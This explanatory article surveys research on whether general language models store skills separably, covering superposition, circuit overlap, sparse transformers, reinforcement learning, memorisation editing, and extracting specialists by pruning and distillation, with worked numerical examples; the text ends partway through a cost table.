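One reply is that teaching a common skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it on the job. Patel accepts this for tools such as browsers, but says most jobs also depend on skills particular to one company. Teaching common skills during training would make sense even for a model that generalised well, so developers' spending on targeted data is, by itself, weak evidence that models generalise badly.

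A better reply on whether breadth is necessary is that the targeted exercises are added to broad pretraining. They show that breadth was not enough, but they don't show that it was unnecessary. A spreadsheet exercise may be useful only to a model that can already read the instructions and do arithmetic. The ARC-AGI-3 results also count against the idea that general models are just bundles of narrow skills, because the environments were meant to be new to the model. These results are not conclusive, since OpenAI could have trained GPT-6 Astra on similar games.

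To settle the matter, a developer would have to train a specialist on the same paid data as a general model, with the same computation but no unrelated text. Large developers have little reason to try this because they already have a general model that they can sell to everyone.

### The case for specialising anyway

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the field should aim for specialists whatever the current rankings are. They say humans seem general only because people cannot see what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but programs that play much better than he does are no longer difficult to write. They add that competition between companies should favour AI systems suited to one job, just as evolution tends to favour organisms suited to one way of life.

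They also extend their argument about limited capacity. A fixed budget $E$ spread evenly over $n$ tasks leaves $E/n$ for each, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better. This assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a model learned six classes of task together in less time than it took to learn the easiest one alone. Also, no developer tries to cover an infinite number of tasks. The argument from competition has a similar weakness, because companies that wanted a specialist have so far mostly adapted general models.

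Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. That is true, but it applies to every system, specialised or not, and does not show whether learning about law helps a model write code.

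Their proposal is broader than the word "specialisation" suggests. They want systems that can quickly learn to exceed humans at any important task, and they would measure progress by how fast the systems learn. They recommend giving a system generic knowledge through self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own data, as language models do in pretraining. By their measure, a general model that picks up a puzzle from a few examples in its prompt is closer to the goal than a tiny network that has to train again for each puzzle.

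## How skills are stored in a trained network

Test scores alone cannot show whether a general model is a collection of specialized parts. That depends on how the network stores its skills, which also determines whether one skill can be removed without damaging others. If the same neurons handle Python and French, removing the model's French will damage its Python.

### Three features in two neurons

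A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is inside a quotation". A circuit computes features from other features, eventually producing an answer. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so networks do not follow the simplest layout, in which each feature has its own neuron.

One explanation is *superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activations. Michaud and colleagues mention another possible reason, which is that a network's design does not always favour lining features up with single neurons.

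Suppose a network stores three features in two neurons, using directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1=(1,\,0),\qquad f_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad f_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the results, and replacing any negative total with zero. If only feature 2 is present, the totals are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so the readings are 0, 1 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, their readings are only 0.5 each. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

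The table shows the three readings when one feature is present, before and after deleting a neuron.

| Feature present | Both neurons | Without neuron 1 | Without neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Deleting neuron 1 destroys feature 1 and weakens features 2 and 3, though a little further training could repair those two by scaling them up by a third. Deleting neuron 2 leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable. Neither deletion isolates feature 2, because the neuron that preserves it also preserves feature 3.

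### Which parts different tasks share

A transformer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which are large groups of neurons that process each token separately. Early evidence that different tasks share components came from attention heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared how GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, works out which of two people in a sentence receives something and how it names the colour of an object in a list. About 78% of the heads in the circuits for these two tasks were common to both.

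Those tasks are similar, since both require picking one item out of earlier text. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested five models on six more varied tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science exam questions. For each example, they ranked the model's parts by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of parts kept for at least half of its examples. They then set each circuit's activations to zero and measured the loss of accuracy.

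When circuits were made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, deleting a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting another task's circuit. With a different ranking method, the gap was 5.4 points. When circuits were made of individual neurons, deleting a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task far more than deleting another task's circuit. But the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example.

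Overlap between blocks is weak evidence about whether skills share neurons, since each block contains thousands of them. The neuron results are more encouraging for extracting a skill, but keeping only the recurring neurons would discard most of what any single example uses. The circuits also depend heavily on the ranking method. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the circuits of heads and blocks that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

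Other studies found more separation. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), 73% of the heads that represented a task were the same under two styles of prompting, while unrelated tasks often used different heads. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, made specialised mathematics and coding models fail completely by removing the roughly 10% of neurons most selective for the task, although those neurons may also have had other functions. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those found by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to separate features in superposition. Individual neurons may therefore be better units to remove than the theory of superposition suggests.

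Even when tasks share an attention head, it may not do the same job in each. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models statements about which of three points were connected. One instruction asked whether a path ran from A through B to C, and another asked whether A connected directly to C. They slightly changed one head's output and measured the effect on later heads. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, changing the instruction more than doubled the head's effect on one later head and reversed the sign of its small effect on another.

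In two larger models, they also added a fixed vector to the activations in an early layer. The models then answered about a different connection from the one in the prompt, and the same heads responded to the new fact. A developer therefore can't use a head's role in one task to predict how deleting it would affect another.

### Training with almost all connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make circuits simpler by limiting the network's connections. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made it harder to spread a concept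 over many neurons.

They tested the models on 20 tasks that each required a simple choice, such as whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that kept the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer. They froze every other part at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same loss in ordinary models that predicted Python equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

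The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they are not fully isolated. A more complex circuit for counting brackets uses six channels that have 283 connections to other parts of the network. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several parts that also had other functions.

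Sparse models are impractical because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as ordinary models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers, but inefficient when the nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. Their experiment shows that circuits for small coding tasks can be compact, but because the models were trained only on Python, it doesn't show that sparsity would separate Python from French.

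A later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, raises a more basic problem with the method. It found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three language tasks, with a weaker and less consistent benefit on the third. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". About 30 parts were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". The model had no reason to learn this task, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that did something else.

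Some extracted circuits also used a different rule from the original model. One task required choosing "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. The search used only sentences about two people of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using either name. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the extracted circuits gave it a probability near zero. A developer who wants a small model can still use an assembled circuit if it works on every input the product will receive, but the circuit is poor evidence about how the original network stored the skill.

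Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights without choosing a task. They deleted one weight at a time, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. A rule counted if it covered at most half the text and reliably accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect on new text. They found such rules for 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model. In a separate pair of models with the same architecture, they found them for 9.6% of the weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training increased the share of weights that a short rule could describe, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no rule that met these criteria.

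### A small change is not a small skill

Fine-tuning experiments can give the impression that a skill is stored in very few parameters. In 2023, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned an early language model on various tasks, then copied the new values of about 0.01% of its parameters back into the original model. The patched model recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. They called this skill localisation.

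Reinforcement learning can work with even smaller changes. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports training a Qwen2.5 model with billions of parameters to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by adjusting 13 numbers. Together, those numbers take up 26 bytes.

The model that solves the problems is $f(x;\theta_0+\Delta)$, where $\theta_0$ is the original parameters and $\Delta$ is the change. $\Delta$ takes up 26 bytes, too few to hold the rules of arithmetic, the meaning of English words and a method for breaking a problem into steps. It can be this small because $\theta_0$ already provides nearly everything the model needs to solve the problems, and a network that kept only the altered parameters would be useless. The vector that Mohapatra and Bassett added works in a similar way, by redirecting a computation that the model could already perform.

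The size of an update therefore measures how far the pretrained model was from the desired behaviour. A small update does not show that the skill uses only a small part of the network. Testing that requires deleting the parts that supposedly do not matter and checking whether the model can still perform the skill.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If a few bytes of change can make a model much better at mathematics, perhaps reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that pretraining already supplied. Yue and colleagues argued for this in 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt solves the problem within $k$ attempts with probability

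$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. A base model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. This evidence suggests that the training makes correct solutions more likely without adding new ones, and that it may even make the model stop using some approaches that occasionally work.

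A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, especially when the answer is a small whole number and the model gets hundreds of attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if another model also judged its reasoning correct. Under this rule, the trained model kept its lead on competition mathematics even with many attempts. The result depends on how well the judging model detects faulty reasoning.

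To test whether longer training makes a difference, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles (*ProRL*, 2025). On some puzzles, the starting model failed every attempt, while the trained model often succeeded. This suggests that the earlier experiments may have stopped too soon or used tasks on which the base model was already good. But the starting model may still have had some ability on the puzzles it failed, because a model that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost certainly fail 256 times in a row.

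An artificial task avoids some of this uncertainty because researchers control everything the model has seen. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ to $f(g(x))$*, taught a model invented string operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two operations in sequence. The model learned to combine operations it had not seen together, and it could also handle sequences of more than two. This is a new ability in the ordinary sense, though it consists of combining skills the model already had.

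The two sides disagree partly about what should count as new. The experiments are consistent with the idea that pretraining supplies components, while reinforcement learning makes some uses of them more reliable and can combine them in new ways. Ran-Milo and colleagues' equation-solving experiment also fits this idea, since the pretrained model learned hard problems best when it also practised easy ones. Neither side has shown that reinforcement learning can replace the pretrained components. A narrow model made this way still needs the pretrained network, even if its final skill did not exist before reinforcement learning.

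### Separating memory from reasoning

A model might be easier to divide by kind of computation than by subject. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate the weights that recite memorised text from those that do more general work. They used curvature, which measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights move away from a point where it is low. For a small change $\delta$ near such a point,

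$$\Delta L\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives that also appears in influence functions.

A mechanism that many inputs share has high average curvature, because disturbing it hurts the network's performance on all of them. Weights that store a single passage matter a lot for that passage but very little for other inputs, so their average curvature is lower. Suppose a shared direction has curvature 1 on each of 1,000 examples, while a direction that stores one passage has curvature 100 on that passage and zero on the other 999. The averages are 1 and 0.1, so sorting by average curvature ranks the shared direction higher.

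The full matrix $H$ is far too large to compute, so Merullo and colleagues estimated it separately for each weight matrix $W$. They collected the activations $a$ entering $W$ and the gradients $g$ at its output, and formed two smaller matrices:

$$A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

The eigenvectors of these matrices are the independent directions in which activations and gradients vary, and the eigenvalues measure how much they vary. Let $G$ have eigenvectors $u_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and $A$ have eigenvectors $v_j$ with eigenvalues $\mu_j$. Then

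$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j$$

and the estimated curvature of each component is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the others to zero. They did this to two of the MLP matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 32 layers. The procedure doesn't need to know which passages the model has memorised, although they used examples of memorised text to choose the layers.

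| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit damaged arithmetic more than factual recall. In one problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it gave their sum as 220 instead of 260.

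Merullo and colleagues cannot say why. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may use a precise general procedure for arithmetic that it rarely needs for other text. The components involved would have low average curvature in either case, because curvature reflects how widely the model uses a component across its data and doesn't directly distinguish reasoning from memory. The edit also raised perplexity on ordinary text by about 20%, and they warn that the memorised passages may return with further training.

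### A core with little knowledge

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has proposed building a small "cognitive core", a model with perhaps a billion parameters that can reason, use tools and recognise when to look something up, but without most of the encyclopaedic knowledge of today's models. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, he argued that today's models are large partly because they memorise so much of the internet, and that this memory may even hinder their thinking.

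The curvature study supports part of this proposal. Logical reasoning and the use of a supplied source survived an edit that damaged recall. Most of the facts the model lost were also ones it could look up. Accuracy barely changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on naming a company's chief executive. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models similarly knew little virology but could answer questions from a passage about it.

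The damage to arithmetic is a problem for the proposal because arithmetic seems to belong in a reasoning core, but it was lost along with the facts. Karpathy's model could solve the sheep problem with a calculator, but it would then have to call the calculator for even trivial sums. Any other precise skill it rarely uses might be lost in the same way.

The edited model is also far from a cognitive core. It kept at least 74% of its original score on factual questions answered from memory, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model reasons with very little stored factual knowledge.

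The edit left the model the same size, because setting a component to zero removes one pattern spread across a whole weight matrix without changing the matrix's dimensions. Merullo and colleagues suggest that their results might mean developers can train smaller models for reasoning, but they did not try it. The experiment therefore does not test Karpathy's claim about size, though his claim about separating knowledge from reasoning looks partly right.

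## Extracting a skill by pruning or distillation

The curvature experiment removed abilities from a network without making it smaller. A developer can use pruning or distillation to get a small Python model out of a large general one. A pruned model keeps some of the original parameters, while a distilled one learns only from the large model's outputs.

### How pruning works

The developer first chooses what kind of part to delete. Deleting single weights is a poor way to reduce a model's compute, because a matrix with scattered zeros keeps its dimensions. Deleting a neuron shrinks the matrices on either side of it. The parameters deleted together form a group, $g$. For a neuron, the group is its bias and all the weights leading into and out of it. In a transformer, a group can also be an attention head or one dimension of the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from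 and adds to.

Each group then gets a score for how much the target skill depends on it. Let $\theta_g^*$ be the network's parameters with group $g$ set to zero, and let $\mathcal{D}_N$ be the target distribution, such as Python files. Michaud and colleagues use the size of the change in average loss:

$$s_g=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_N}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y)-L(f(x;\theta_g^*),y)\big]\Big|$$

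Calculating this *ablation score* exactly means running the target data through the network again for every group. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, has about 131,000 neurons in its MLP blocks, so researchers estimate the scores instead. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each parameter, and the estimate assumes that this slope stays the same all the way to zero:

$$\hat s_g=\Big|\sum_{i\in g}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\,(-\theta_i)\Big|$$

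This is the *attribution score*. One calculation of the gradient supplies the scores for all the groups.

The developer removes the lowest-scoring groups of parameters until the network is small enough. Recovery training on the target data then adjusts the remaining parameters to make up for the ones removed.

A made-up network has four neurons, and its output is the sum of their contributions. On a typical Python input, the correct output is 10 and the network gives 9, so its squared error is 1. On a typical French input, it correctly gives 10. Deleting a neuron sets its outgoing weight to zero.

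| Neuron | Adds on Python | Change in Python loss if deleted | Estimate from the gradient | Adds on French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +35 | +10 | 4 |
| B | 3 | +15 | +6 | 0 |
| C | 2 | +8 | +4 | 1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −2 | 5 |

The scores are the absolute values of these changes. Both columns rank C and D lowest, so a developer who wants to keep half the neurons would delete those two. Deleting them lowers the Python output to 8 and raises the loss to 4. Recovery training can fix this by increasing the outgoing weights of A and B by a quarter, which brings the output to 10.

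The French output falls from 10 to 4, then rises to 5 during recovery training, even though that training uses only Python. Neuron A contributes to both languages, so no choice of neurons to keep can preserve all of the Python output while removing all of the French.

In the example, deleting C and D together raises the loss by 3, while their separate changes add up to 7, so scores calculated one at a time do not predict the effect of a large cut. The gradient estimate is also much too low for important neurons. If the network had been exactly right on Python, the gradient would have been zero and so would every estimate.

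### Making a network easier to prune

A developer can also train the network to rely on fewer neurons before cutting it. *Group lasso* adds a penalty to the loss for each group's overall size:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_N}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y)\big]+\lambda\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Group lasso favours concentrating the weights in a few neurons. Two neurons of sizes 3 and 4 have a total penalty of 7, while one neuron of size 5 and one of size 0 have a penalty of 5. Ordinary weight decay penalizes both cases equally, since the squares add up to 25 in each. The group lasso penalty also shrinks a neuron just as strongly when the neuron is small, so it can reduce the neuron's size to zero.

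### Two parity tasks in one network

Michaud and colleagues first tested pruning on small parity networks. Each network had learned six 3-bit atomic tasks and two composite tasks, one combining the first three atomic tasks and the other the last three. The two composites shared no input positions. The researchers scored every neuron on the first composite and removed the lowest-scoring ones, hoping to keep that task and lose the other.

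Accuracy on the first composite task fell quickly as neurons were pruned. Training for another 1,000 steps on that task restored accuracy at pruning levels where the network had failed. A network starting from random weights could not have learned the task in so few steps, so the pruned network must have kept part of the mechanism.

Even after the researchers had pruned as much as they could while keeping the first composite task recoverable, a little training often restored some accuracy on the second. Some neurons, like neuron A in the example, had high scores for both tasks. The overlap varied with the network's width and random starting point, and in some networks pruning for one task did remove the other.

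Group-lasso training worked better. After 10,000 steps on the first composite with this penalty, the researchers could remove more neurons without losing that task, and could not recover the second task at any level of pruning. They don't report a run with the same extra training but no penalty, so some of the forgetting may have come from training longer on one task.

### Even digits

The next test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with recognizing even digits as the narrow skill. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and classified 98.7% of all test digits correctly. Michaud and colleagues compared four ways of making a smaller network that reached 97% accuracy on even digits, and recorded how many training examples each method needed at each network size.

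For a given number of neurons, both pruning methods reached the required accuracy with fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. One pruned with group lasso during training, and the other removed neurons by attribution score and then did recovery training. Only pruning reliably reached 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

Cutting the network quickly to its final size and then training it back up often worked best, even if accuracy collapsed after the cut. Group lasso was very sensitive to its settings, so the simpler method is more attractive to a developer who can make only a few attempts.

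### Python from a general language model

In their main language model test, Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B to predict Python files. Removing neurons without further training raised the loss quickly. Group lasso made the model easier to prune but slightly worse at Python. Ordinary pruning followed by recovery training seemed more efficient overall.

They therefore compared this simpler method with training new networks from scratch on Python, and with distilling the larger Llama-3.1-8B into new networks. For a given final size and amount of Python data, pruning reached a substantially lower loss than either alternative. One model pruned of half its MLP neurons and a fifth of its residual-stream dimensions matched the original's Python loss after about 5,400 steps of recovery training. The original did not get this extra Python training, so part of the recovery may be the usual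 benefit of fine-tuning.

The comparison doesn't include the training needed to produce the general model. Meta trained the Llama 3.2 models on up to 9 trillion tokens, and made the 1-billion-parameter version by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and training the pruned model with outputs from larger models.

The comparison with distillation was also uneven, because the pruned network started from pretrained weights and the distilled student from random ones. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretraining a student before distillation substantially improved it, and they acknowledge that their training settings were probably not the best for any of the methods. A pretrained student with better settings might have closed some of the gap.

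Pruning the lowest-scoring parts gave a better model at first than pruning at random, but recovery training eliminated the difference. With half the neurons removed, the two methods reached almost the same final loss. Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has no separate "Python" neurons, as superposition would predict.

Another possible reason is that long enough training can rebuild lost mechanisms, so equal results at the end do not mean that the deleted neurons were equally useful. A further possible reason is that the scores were unreliable for part of the network. On a logarithmic scale, estimated and exact scores correlated at 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual-stream dimensions, so scored pruning of those dimensions was already close to random.

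Michaud and colleagues did not test the pruned model outside Python, so they did not show that it is narrow, only that it is smaller. Pruning neurons at random worked just as well for Python, which is a reason to doubt that the choice of neurons removed much unrelated ability. Any loss of other skills may have come mostly from the model's smaller size and its later training only on Python.

### Pruning for a chosen language, subject and task

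More recent methods take the intended use into account when choosing what to remove. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Cus-Prun, which requires no training after pruning. To produce a model that answers questions about education in German, for example, Cus-Prun takes one set of German documents on many subjects, another set about education in many languages, and a third set of question-answering examples.

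For each document $c$, a neuron's relevance is the amount by which deleting it changes the output $h$ of its layer:

$$\left\|h_{\text{without neuron}}(c)-h(c)\right\|_2$$

Cus-Prun deletes only neurons that are irrelevant to the language, the subject and the task. A neuron is irrelevant to German, for example, if it ranks near the bottom for every German document.

This rule keeps much more than the user asked for. A neuron that matters only for German poetry counts as relevant to German, so it stays in the education model. Each added requirement narrows the user's target but adds another way for a neuron to be kept.

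The results fit this reading. The table shows Llama3-8B's average scores on general English benchmarks and on three kinds of specialised use after the method removed 25% of its parameters.

| Tests | Original | Pruned | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 64.1 | 51.4 | 80% |
| Chosen languages | 46.7 | 38.9 | 83% |
| Chosen subjects | 59.8 | 53.2 | 89% |
| Chosen tasks | 57.0 | 52.2 | 92% |

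The pruned models lost somewhat more general ability than specialised ability, but they kept most of both. Accuracy fell most on problems that take several steps. On English school mathematics, it dropped from 58.3% to 37.0%. The curvature edit damaged arithmetic in a similar way. The method did better with a larger model and a Chinese medical target. Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model kept 96% of its score on a Chinese medical exam and 88% of its general score.

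Zhao and colleagues also removed whole layers to prune Llama3-8B by 45%. The pruned model ran 1.8 times as fast as the original and kept 85% of its score on the expert tests and 77% of its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The three expert tests here were all multiple choice or classification, where guessing earns a fair number of points.

Cus-Prun outscored the rival methods in nearly every comparison, often by a wide margin. But Zhao and colleagues allowed no retraining, which normally follows pruning with at least one of the rivals, LLM-Pruner. Several of the models pruned by rival methods could barely produce an answer. The researchers say it is unknown whether models pruned with Cus-Prun can be trained further, which matters to anyone who wants to repair those models' mathematical ability.

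### Scoring single weights

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, score individual weights instead of neurons. They start from the problem in the four-neuron example, that the gradient is near zero in a well-trained network. The loss then depends mainly on its curvature, so they build on Wanda, an existing method that uses a simple estimate of curvature. For the weight $W_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ to output $i$, the score is

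$$S_{ij}=W_{ij}^2\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(x_j^{(m)}\big)^2$$

where $x_j^{(m)}$ is the value of input $j$ on example $m$. A weight matters if it is large and its input is often active.

Tian and colleagues calculate this score on 128 samples of general text and on 128 examples from the target tasks. If an input is much more active on one of the two sets, its weights get the score from that set. If the input is about equally active on both, its weights get the sum of the two scores, so shared weights are the least likely to be pruned.

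The task-aware version of Wanda was tested on Qwen-3 32B, with general knowledge, medical exams and school science as the target tasks. With half the weights set to zero, average accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 67.3% for ordinary Wanda and 72.5% for the original model, though general knowledge was slightly worse than with ordinary Wanda. With 75% removed, average accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 34.0% for ordinary Wanda, and with 90% removed both methods were close to guessing. Using task information therefore added about one point at 50% and 75%, far too little to make up for the accuracy lost to heavy pruning.

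Tian and colleagues found that the lower layers mostly contained shared weights, while the upper layers divided into general and task-specific ones, which would suggest a natural place to separate a skill. However, they used the same cut-off for "about equally active" in every layer. If activations are larger in the upper layers, the differences between the two sets will be too, and more weights will look specialised.

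### How much a specialised model can lose

Siam and colleagues measured how performance falls as pruning increases, using the specialised mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5. All four models had broad pretraining behind them. For each neuron, the researchers compared its average activation $\mu$ on target prompts with its activation on general questions and conversation:

$$S=\frac{\mu_{\text{target}}-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\sigma}$$

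Here $\sigma$ is the neuron's standard deviation over all the prompts. They removed the neurons with the lowest scores from every MLP block, then used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, to restore performance. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | Original | 15% removed | After fine-tuning | 35% removed | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
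| Mathematics, 7 billion | 94.5 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 57.9 | 73.8 |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 22.4 | 51.3 |
| Code, 7 billion | 85.4 | 74.4 | 82.9 | 43.3 | 68.3 |
| Code, 1.5 billion | 62.8 | 38.4 | 51.2 | 6.7 | 31.1 |

Siam and colleagues put the pruning limit at 15–20%, beyond which accuracy falls faster. This limit fits the mathematics models reasonably well, but pruning only 5% of the small coding model's neurons cut its accuracy from 62.8% to 47.6%. Larger models tolerated pruning better, probably because they had more neurons with similar functions.

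Heavily pruned models also had trouble ending their output. With 30% of its neurons removed, the larger mathematics model ended up repeating itself on 99.7% of the problems. It still solved 69% of them, often giving the right answer and then continuing to write. Fine-tuning reduced the repetition rate to 23%.

Scored pruning clearly beat random pruning, unlike in the Python experiment. The two findings are compatible because Siam and colleagues compared the methods before fine-tuning, a stage at which the Llama scores had also helped. Choosing the right neurons therefore matters most to someone who cannot retrain the pruned model.

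The score doesn't measure how much the target task uses a neuron in absolute terms. A neuron with average activation 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 elsewhere gets the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4, if their activations vary equally. Because some neurons needed for mathematics are even more active on other tasks, the method will remove them. Siam and colleagues think the loss of such shared neurons explains why heavy pruning does so much damage.

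This kind of pruning changed the models' responses to general questions and conversation more than random pruning did, and more than removing the neurons most specific to the target. But the researchers measured how similar the responses were to the original model's, not whether they were correct. The savings were modest, with the larger model using 26% less memory and running 19% faster after losing 35% of its MLP neurons.

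### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

In distillation, a teacher gives the student a probability for every possible next token, which is more information than the data alone provides. After the code `for i in`, a Python file shows only the token that came next, while the teacher's probabilities can show the student, from that one example, that several continuations would have been reasonable.

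The teacher first gives each token $a$ a score $z_a$, called a logit. A number $\tau$, the *temperature*, controls how these scores become probabilities:

$$p_a(\tau)=\frac{e^{z_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/\tau}}$$

Suppose the candidate tokens are `range`, `items` and `data`, with scores of 4, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. At temperature 2, they are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the less likely tokens have more influence on what the student learns.

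Training moves the student's probabilities $p^S$ towards the teacher's probabilities $p^T$ by reducing

$$L_{\text{KD}}=-\tau^2\sum_a p_a^T(\tau)\,\ln p_a^S(\tau)$$

The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. Developers can mix this loss with the ordinary one, which uses the actual next token.

Michaud and colleagues used a distillation temperature of 20 for digits and 2 for Python. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found that a temperature of 1 worked best for language models. The higher temperature may be another reason distillation did poorly in the Python comparison.

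### When distillation saves computation

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web text. They fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss, usually to within about 1%:

$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\Big(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\,d_1}\Big)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

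$L_T$ is the teacher's loss, and the student has $N_S$ parameters and trains on $D_S$ tokens. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining symbols are fitted constants. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through $L_T$.

A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the middle factor, because its predictions are harder to imitate. Beyond some point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, which Busbridge and colleagues call the *capacity gap*. The strongest available teacher may therefore not be the best one for training a small specialist.

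Whether distillation saves compute depends on whether the teacher's training is counted. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and running a model takes about two. If an 8-billion-parameter teacher was trained on a trillion tokens, and a 1-billion-parameter student learns from it on 100 billion, distillation takes about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations, including running the teacher on the student's tokens. Training the teacher took about 4.8 × 10²².

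| Cost | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student | $0.6\times10^{21}$ |
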